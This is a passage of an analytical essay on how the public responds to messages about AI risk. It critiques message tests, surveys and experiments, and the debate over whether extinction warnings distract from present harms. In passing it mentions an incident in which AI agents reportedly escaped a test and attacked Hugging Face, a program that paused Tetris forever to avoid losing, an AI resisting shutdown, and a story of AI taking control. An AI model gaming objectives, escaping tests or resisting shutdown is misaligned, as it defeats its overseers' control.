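Trippenbach and colleagues ran the American test to support their case for leading with jobs and children. It was a joint project of the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

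The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the best and the worst. The study aimed to find messages that would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, although the paper also describes people as choosing the most and least "compelling" messages. On average, each person saw every message three or four times, and together they answered almost 16,000 questions.

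This technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Researchers like it because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give nearly all of them high marks, whereas making them choose shows which they prefer. To illustrate the scoring, suppose 100 people see the same four messages once, and a message's score is the number who choose it as best minus the number who choose it as worst.

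| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 5 | 45 | −40 |

These MaxDiff scores measure which messages people prefer to the others on the list. They add up to zero however effective the messages are, so a score of −40 doesn't mean that the extinction message put anyone off. Suppose that 10 per cent of these people would have signed a petition without reading anything. The extinction message might raise that to 30 per cent and the jobs message to 36 per cent, or they might raise it to only 10.1 and 10.4 per cent. People could rank the messages identically in both cases, which would produce the same table. To measure a message's effect, researchers have to compare its readers with people who did not read it, or with the same people beforehand.

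A message's score also depends on the other messages on the list. If the researchers replaced the weapons message with one that many people preferred to the jobs message, the jobs message would lose some of its 45 votes and its score would fall, even though nobody would find it less persuasive than before.

### What the Americans preferred

Messages about jobs did best in the real test. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores of any theme. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as worst, and existential risk scored lowest overall.

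The result fits a contrast between tangible and abstract dangers better than one between present and future dangers. Messages about an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which would be a catastrophe, beat those about inequality and mental health, which are both present-day harms. Trippenbach and colleagues attributed this to worries about global security, and noted that the test ran just before *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, appeared on Netflix. Advocates might take the result as a reason to open with AI-assisted weapons and skip present-day harms, which is close to the approach that Soares criticised in Washington.

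Because each theme had only three messages, one bad message could lower its average substantially. In the mental health theme, this message was a story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

The same problem limits what the test can show about extinction. Three short messages cannot represent every way of talking about it, and their writers already thought it was the wrong theme for the public. Keeping all the messages about the same length removed one possible source of bias, but could not ensure that the writers made an equally good case for every theme. The test would have been fairer if advocates such as Soares had written the extinction messages. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a few of the many possible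 messages.

They concluded that a message's theme mattered more than how it was presented. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that stated a risk did better than storytelling or appeals to what other people think. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that stories about one victim raised concern more than statistics did, which seems to conflict with this result, but the studies tested messages differently. Participants in the *vivid* experiment read a whole story and reported their concern before and after it, so the researchers could see that every story had some effect. A one-line message has little room to describe a victim, and a MaxDiff score cannot show whether concern went up.

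The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, which overstates the result. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so a campaigner would have less reason to avoid mentioning extinction to students than to pensioners. However, only about one American adult in eight is under 25, so the finding for that group probably rests on little more than 100 people. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. The over-65s engaged most strongly with children and jobs, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People without children still ranked the children theme second.

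Campaigners have already begun to use these results. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an organisation that would supply free, tested messages about AI, as Climate Outreach does for climate change in Britain. It describes Seismic's test as "a first read on what lands". That description is fair if "lands" means that people liked a message better than the alternatives, but too generous if it means that the message changed what anyone did.

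### What British readers were willing to do

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action more directly. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap", where majorities worry about AI but very few people campaign on it. The lab planned to show different groups different harms, then measure what people said they would do and whether they took real steps such as signing a petition.

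The trial that followed, published in March 2026, had 3,467 British participants. The lab registered its plans in advance and randomly assigned what each participant read. It tested 11 arguments, on subjects including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by a superintelligence. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, although people mention them most often unprompted, and extinction came last. The lab's own summary is in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026), which also appeared on ZNetwork as *The data center fight is going global*.

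Secondhand reports give some of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the leading theme at 100 and scaled the others to it, so the scores are probably not percentages of people. If so, the index shows that the environmental argument raised willingness about seven times as much as the extinction argument, but not how large either increase was. The increases could have been 10 points and 1.4 points on some scale, or 1 point and 0.14.

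Even so, the trial is better evidence than a MaxDiff test about what messages do. Random assignment should make the groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in their willingness to act afterwards probably comes from the arguments. Small differences are less reliable, so the gap between first and last place is more trustworthy than the exact order in the middle. If the lab divided its participants evenly, each argument had only about 300 readers. If a quarter of the people in each of two such groups were inclined to sign a petition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points.

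Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes little effort, but it is more than Seismic's respondents had to do. The total combines readers of all the arguments, so it does not show whether those who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. Some signers would have signed without reading any of the arguments.

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This part of the result is a correlation, because the lab could assign people arguments but not emotions. People already inclined to campaign may get angry more easily. The finding also matches what the lab already believed. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it had named grievances as the first of five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious of them.

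If anger does drive action, messages about extinction need not always come last. People usually get angry with somebody, and residents can blame a company for their electricity bills. They have nobody to blame when extinction is described as the result of a runaway machine. But when Coxon resigned in September 2026, the resignation statement named two companies and accused them of gambling with people's lives, so an extinction message can also give people someone to blame. No one has compared that kind of accusation with the environmental argument.

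The lab also has a stake in the answer. It promised funders evidence that campaigners could use immediately, and a strong result is more useful to them than a weak one. According to Manifund, the lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. ZNetwork reported that this fund had moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The article that announced the lab's result urged other funders to support such groups. The lab registered the trial in advance, which limited its freedom to pick a convenient result afterwards, but it still chose the arguments and wrote the conclusions.

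### Why jobs won one test and the environment the other

The simplest explanation is that Seismic's list did not include the environment, so respondents never had to choose between jobs and data centres. Jobs could therefore come first without being the more popular of the two. The British trial had no separate argument about children and AI companions, a topic close to Seismic's second-placed theme. Both studies compared jobs with extinction, and their results on that comparison agree.

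The tasks also differed. Someone choosing between four short messages may pick the subject that matters most to them, whether or not they can imagine doing anything about it. This would explain why jobs won Trippenbach and colleagues' test of what would make people act, even though people in their focus groups rarely connected their own jobs with politics. In the British trial, participants read about a harm and then reported what they were willing to do, so they could be worried about the harm and still say they were unwilling to act.

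The results probably also depended on where and when each study was run. The American researchers thought that inflation and the cost of living had made job losses feel more immediate. In Britain, the lab noticed more anger about child safety in people's written answers during the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of children.

In a separate online experiment by Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The experiment only partly supports the British result because it measured opinions rather than willingness to campaign.

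Both rankings are somewhat out of date because they predate September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic researchers put extinction in the headlines. A message that seemed outlandish in a survey the previous autumn may seem less so after weeks of news coverage. Worry about the environment has been growing too. AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026), published that month, reported that Americans were worried about data centres' effect on electricity prices, power cuts and water supplies. Since the trial, messages about extinction may have gained on those about the environment, or both may have gained on those about jobs.

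### What people worry about

In June 2025, four months before the message test, Seismic carried out a much larger survey, interviewing about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. About 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Forty-two per cent thought the companies developing AI did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did.

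Despite this concern, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the problems facing society. Trippenbach and colleagues inferred that the public sees AI as part of a larger set of pressures, including insecure work and distrust of institutions, and seldom as a problem in its own right. If so, a campaigner can reach people through concerns they already have, but someone may agree with everything the campaigner says about jobs and still think the conversation is about jobs rather than AI.

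The researchers used the survey to look for the people easiest to mobilise. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and a statistical model sorted them into 20 groups by the similarity of their answers. The researchers selected five groups that were concerned about AI or had jobs exposed to it, and that had taken civic action or were likely to. They concentrated on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI heavily but worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, worry more about society and future generations, and 57 per cent of them are concerned about AI making decisions in war.

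Campaigners can use this to decide where to look for supporters, but it is not evidence that messages about near-term harms recruit them. The researchers picked these groups partly because they were already likely to sign petitions, vote or protest, so their willingness to act does not show whether a message about jobs would increase it. The concern about war among World Guardians also suggests that some of the most promising recruits are already thinking about dangers much larger than losing a job.

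Claims about the level of public concern over loss of control conflict. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern was holding steady at around 60 per cent, citing a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own. In 2026 a claim spread that Seismic had found concern falling from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

The steadier figure is safer to use. Seismic's five-country fieldwork took place in a single month, so it could not have measured a two-year trend without an earlier figure from another source. Differences between surveys can look like changes in opinion. For example, if 30 per cent of people are very concerned about something and another 30 per cent are fairly concerned, a pollster can report either 60 or 30 per cent, depending on which answers count. A real collapse in concern would also have strongly supported the paper's argument that extinction warnings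 had failed. The paper's lead author works for Seismic and would have had good reason to mention a collapse, but the paper reports only that concern had stagnated.

A steady 60 per cent makes the message test harder to read as a rejection of the extinction argument. Most people say they are concerned about losing control of AI when a pollster asks, but choose other messages when they have to pick one. They may find the danger real but less urgent, or not see what a petition could do about it. The paper also cites surveys in which both experts and the public thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, and people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen.

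### Why worry does not always lead to action

Social Change Lab's own research shows how far perceived threat and willingness to act can diverge. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the lab had found autonomous weapons most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat. From this, the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) concluded that AI-enabled warfare was the issue most likely to prompt protests. The lab's trial contradicts that inference, because the environment came top when the lab measured willingness to act.

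People can worry a great deal about autonomous weapons and have no obvious way to stop them, but a data centre needs planning permission, and residents can attend the meeting where councillors vote on it. ZNetwork cited a Gallup survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant. In Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people, campaigners lost the first council vote on a huge data centre for Meta, but a party opposed to it then won a council majority in local elections. The Dutch Senate blocked the sale of land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in 2022. Such successes give people elsewhere a reason to think that a petition might work.

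Job losses lack such an obvious target. An employer does not need a permit to stop hiring junior staff, and the people who would have got the jobs may never find out. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on employment and substantial demand for government action. Yet they began their research because AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in rich democracies.

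Measures of opinion can therefore be a poor substitute for measures of behaviour. In experiments where AI systems tried to persuade people, researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes correlated with effects on actions such as signing petitions. A campaign would open with relationships or weapons if it relied on a poll of worries, but with water and electricity if it relied on the British trial.

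### The opening that mobilised best has the weakest link to catastrophe

The opening of a bridging pitch has to both get people to act and give them some reason to accept the argument that follows. Environmental harms did best in the British trial, but they are among the hardest to connect to a catastrophe. Job losses, which did best in the American test, have a clearer link. Reckless AI agents have the strongest link, but they were not one of Seismic's six themes.

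An advocate who mainly wants a testing law may not mind a weak link, because every signature counts equally, but one who wants supporters to worry about extinction needs to know how people's views develop after they sign. The petition in the British trial called for AI regulation, not just limits on data centres, so some people who had just read about environmental damage may have backed rules that went well beyond it. That would be a small spillover in the policies they were willing to support, even if they still gave no thought to extinction.

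## Experiments on what extinction messages do to an audience

Extinction came last when Seismic and Social Change Lab compared themes, and some critics think that warning people about it is counterproductive because it draws attention away from present-day harms. If this distraction hypothesis is right, an extinction-first pitch has a drawback that a ranking of messages would not show. The bridging pitch would have a problem too, because its ending could undo the concern about present-day harms that its opening created.

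### What the critics fear

The best-known version of the hypothesis is in Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The philosopher Huw Price writes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that they even compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

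The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* calls the focus on "long-term imagined risks" a disservice to those whom AI harms today. It cites the water that data centres use for cooling as one example of present damage. A House of Lords committee took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

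The distraction these complaints describe could happen in people's minds, so that someone who reads about extinction worries less afterwards about biased algorithms or lost jobs. It could also happen in institutions, with editors, foundations and legislators giving present-day harms less space, money or time, even if no reader changes their mind. The effect on readers is much easier to test.

### Three experiments on distraction

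In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether messages about existential risk from AI draw attention away from its present harms. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

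The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ.

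Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

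| What participants rated | Month and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
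| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The adjustment matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the unadjusted tests would, on average, fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

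The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest. The average rise of 0.28 is what we would see if 28 readers in 100 moved up by one point and the rest did not move. The distraction hypothesis predicts negative numbers in the rows on immediate harms, but only one of the seven is negative. In February the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms, although the evidence for this was weaker in June.

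The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed the threshold after adjustment and did not recur in the larger June study. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts the June effect between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among Americans, but a very small one is still possible. Half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June study could not have detected a different reaction among British readers.

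Immediate harms also worried people more than catastrophe did, whichever headlines they read. In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. The scale may be partly responsible, since someone who gives job losses a nine can rate extinction only one point higher. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reported that people were much more worried about present risks, which fits the answers on capability and likelihood but not those on impact.

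This is reassuring for a speaker who moves from present harms to extinction, because ending on extinction probably won't make listeners less concerned about chatbots. But the pitch depends on concern about present harms spreading to extinction, and the study offers little support for that. When Hoes and Gilardi looked at which answers rose and fell together, existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, so people do not treat them as one worry. Their article concentrates on the reverse direction, how catastrophe headlines affect concern about immediate harms.

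### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Five headlines in a paid survey can't show how institutions divide their attention. A reader can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and foundations have fixed budgets. For this reason, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the distraction claim contested. They accept that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the claim for individuals, but also cite an argument that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

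News coverage gives little support to critics who say that existential risk crowds out present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent and environmental ones in 1.86 per cent. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on present harms, that would have displaced about one article in 14.

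These percentages are approximate because the AI model used to sort the articles put about 15 per cent of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. The researchers also had to leave out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. However, *Disappointment or hype* (2026) had a similar result, finding that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures.

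Figures for "AI safety" coverage can be misleading here because they include ordinary faults as well as extinction risk. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and the same colleagues found that a fifth of American articles on AI's harms covered safety, failures and limitations. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about how easily people could get round ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Both news datasets end in October 2024, so they cannot show which coverage the extinction headlines of September 2026 displaced.

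Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest analysis of the institutional claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct it as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

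Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone worried about AI, and in industries such as tobacco they usually played down the dangers of their products. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

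Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing toxic and biased material from training data would reduce present harms, but on some views it would do nothing about existential risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so he is not neutral in this dispute.

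They also rely on an earlier study of searches and funding, which found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the risk of extinction from AI became news in spring 2023. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its previous grant. In the search data, greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other topics showed no clear relationship.

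However, growth alone doesn't rule out distraction. Funding for work on present harms could rise from $10 million to $12 million a year when it would have risen to $15 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. The grants and searches can't be used to detect that $3 million loss because they don't show what funders would otherwise have done.

The critics' best example is the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. This reasonably explains the agenda, but the officials at those tables still spent most of their time on catastrophe.

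Price's objection to the Nature editorial is about whether existential risk deserves attention. If an engineer stopped painting a ship to look for icebergs, few passengers would call it a distraction. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price treats that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the human species. Nature's editors could dismiss the danger only if they were extremely confident that the risk was below that limit, and Price doubts they had the expertise to judge.

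Price says the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, in reply to the possible objection that this rule would forbid almost anything because someone can always imagine a disaster. The rule doesn't determine how to split a budget between a possible catastrophe and a certain present harm, and Price wants regulators to deal with both. But it does show that much of the quarrel over distraction is about the size of the risk, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten won't be persuaded by evidence that the topic takes up seven per cent of the news.

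### Fearful, hopeful and mixed warnings

Extinction messages may fail to persuade people even if they don't harm other causes. Johanna Roniger tested several for a master's dissertation at Oxford and described the results in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

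The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 per cent of those who read the fearful article gave existential risk a 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with six. The share who gave it a 1 was a third of the control group's.

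Roniger also asked about policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the fearful article.

People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, but so were people who thought regulation would be effective, and that belief seemed to matter even more. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect on their sense of the risk. Like Social Change Lab's finding about anger, these are only correlations. Someone who already distrusted AI may have been both more frightened by the article and more likely to support regulation.

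The study used one article for each tone, all written by Roniger, so something other than tone may explain the differences in their effects. Roniger also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, and it shows that a single article about catastrophe can change what people think, at least for the duration of a survey.

### Three minutes of reading

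Noah Wilson ran a smaller pilot study to find out which explanation of catastrophic risk works best. A hundred Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts. One reported experts' fears, and another explained how AI systems take their goals literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell the honest candidates from the schemers. The last told a story in which AI gradually took control of business and government.

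Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80 per cent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. For the text about the eight-year-old, 52 per cent reported being moderately or much more concerned. Wilson took the results to confirm that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who may have wanted to help. The study had no control group, and nobody stated their level of concern before reading. Wilson asked people how the text had changed their views, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess the expected answer. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by comparing the ratings of people who had read different things.

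The comparison between the texts is more relevant to the bridging pitch. The story of gradual loss of control shifted concern the most, by an average of 1.88 on Wilson's scale, and the text on literal goals shifted it the least, by 1.24. Only 25 people read each text, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Both texts moved from present faults to future catastrophe. The weaker one gave examples such as a program that paused *Tetris* for ever to avoid losing, then asked readers to imagine an AI that designs a nuclear power plant and resists being switched off. If the gap between them is real, starting with present failures is not enough to persuade readers, and how the argument continues matters a good deal.

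### An evening with Nate Soares

The most direct test of an extinction-first speaker took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

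Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose by a full 20-point range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, but a median can move that far when a few people near the middle cross a boundary. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 went up and six went down.

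Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could better appreciate some of the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values, but this is hard to tell when only two experts changed their estimates.

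This audience was very unusual. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying, and 93 per cent agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates the following year. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability of extinction gave a median of 5 per cent, though their version didn't assume that companies would go unimpeded.

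Forty people who completed the first survey did not take the second, and some of them may also have left because they disliked the talk. Others may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is a co-author of the study. The study had no control group, so the effect of Soares's argument can't be separated from the effect of thinking about AI for an hour. The result counts against the idea that people automatically shut out talk of human extinction, but the people most likely to shut it out probably did not attend.

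### Why a persuasive message can still come last

Extinction messages changed beliefs in most of these studies, but extinction did worse than other themes in both comparisons. These results are compatible because the first is about how much beliefs changed and the second is about how the themes ranked. Hoes and Gilardi found both patterns in the same experiment. The catastrophe headlines raised people's estimate of what AI could do to humanity, but that estimate started so low that it stayed below the one for immediate harms. In a test like Seismic's, those readers could have become more worried about extinction and still picked the message about jobs.

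A message can also change beliefs more when people have heard less about its subject. Most people already accept that AI may cost jobs, so telling them again does little to change their beliefs, but it may remind them of something they care about enough to sign a petition. An argument about superintelligence is more likely to be new to them. The Harvard survey fits this explanation, since newcomers' beliefs changed most, although newcomers may simply have been easier to persuade.

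People can also accept that a danger exists without worrying about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 67 per cent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, while 72 per cent worried little or not at all about its risks. An extinction message could raise the first figure considerably and leave the second almost unchanged. This gap helps to explain why Trippenbach and colleagues found that the warnings had not built a movement even though many people believed them.

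A message about the future can still be vivid. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was an invented one about a future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was more compelling than stories based on news reports of past harms. But it followed a single victim, and focusing on one victim also made the present-day stories more effective.

There is less evidence on whether these messages lead people to act. Roniger's fearful and hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say that they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months, but Roniger did not check whether they did. Wilson and the Harvard survey measured only opinions. Hoes and Gilardi asked about supporting and signing a petition in their first study, but their article focuses on what people believed.

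Roniger's results suggest why belief might not lead to action. People's support for regulation depended on whether they thought it would work, and someone newly convinced that AI could kill everyone may see no reason to think a petition would prevent that. After an extinction message, a campaigner may therefore gain more by explaining what a signature could achieve than by making the danger sound worse.

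## Tests of the full sequence from current to future problems

The closest thing to a test of a complete bridging pitch comes from the opinion-research firm Engagious. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Both rounds tested messages on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

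The message the firm eventually recommended starts with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising. The speaker next describes an emerging problem, the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The speaker then turns to the future, when people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI might threaten humans on its own.

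The message ends with six rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. Companies would have to report worrying incidents and would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The United States would tighten its export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

### What a dial test measures

In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The scale often has nine or 100 points, with neutral in the middle (Mitchell, 2015, *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*). Researchers plot the group's combined response as a line to see which sentence won people over or lost them. Public Opinion Strategies, a polling firm, typically recruits 30 to 40 people for a session of 45 minutes to an hour, then splits them into smaller groups to talk.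 These discussions matter because the dial does not record people's reasons.

Without those reasons, a low reading can be hard to interpret. In December 2025, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 British adults for *UK Compass* and tested five messages on a dial from 0 to 100. Some listeners turned the dial below the neutral 50 when they heard that global corporations wanted to replace British workers with AI. The researchers thought these people disliked the prospect rather than the message, which is plausible. Low readings during a description of an AI catastrophe would also be hard to interpret, because a listener might turn the dial down out of fear or disbelief.

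First reactions can also differ from considered ones. The British message about keeping AI under human control in the long term started at 53.9 and finished at 66.1, both the lowest of the five. When participants rated the messages again after thinking about them, they placed it above one about innovation and growth, which had started highest.

In the focus groups for *UK Compass*, one participant compared talk of losing control of AI to the Y2K scare, and another said you could just pull the plug. The researchers advised campaigners to introduce long-term risks through something concrete and close to home, such as a local data centre or a daughter's job prospects. They had only tested messages separately, not in sequence, so this advice was a guess. Engagious's first round came closer to testing the sequence.

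### Support for the rules without the fear

Participants in the first round supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred the specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". A later national survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found a similar pattern. In it, 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 13 per cent supported the standards without reporting that concern.

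This supports the policy version of the bridging pitch, but none of the six rules would stop companies from building more powerful systems or require the listener to give up much. MIRI argued that people would need to fear extinction before they accepted a worldwide halt, and Engagious does not report asking about such a halt.

The first script did much worse at making catastrophe believable. It gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. García Martínez had more success showing British politicians a list of worried experts, but the list included eminent scientists as well as company heads, and the politicians had agreed to a meeting about AI.

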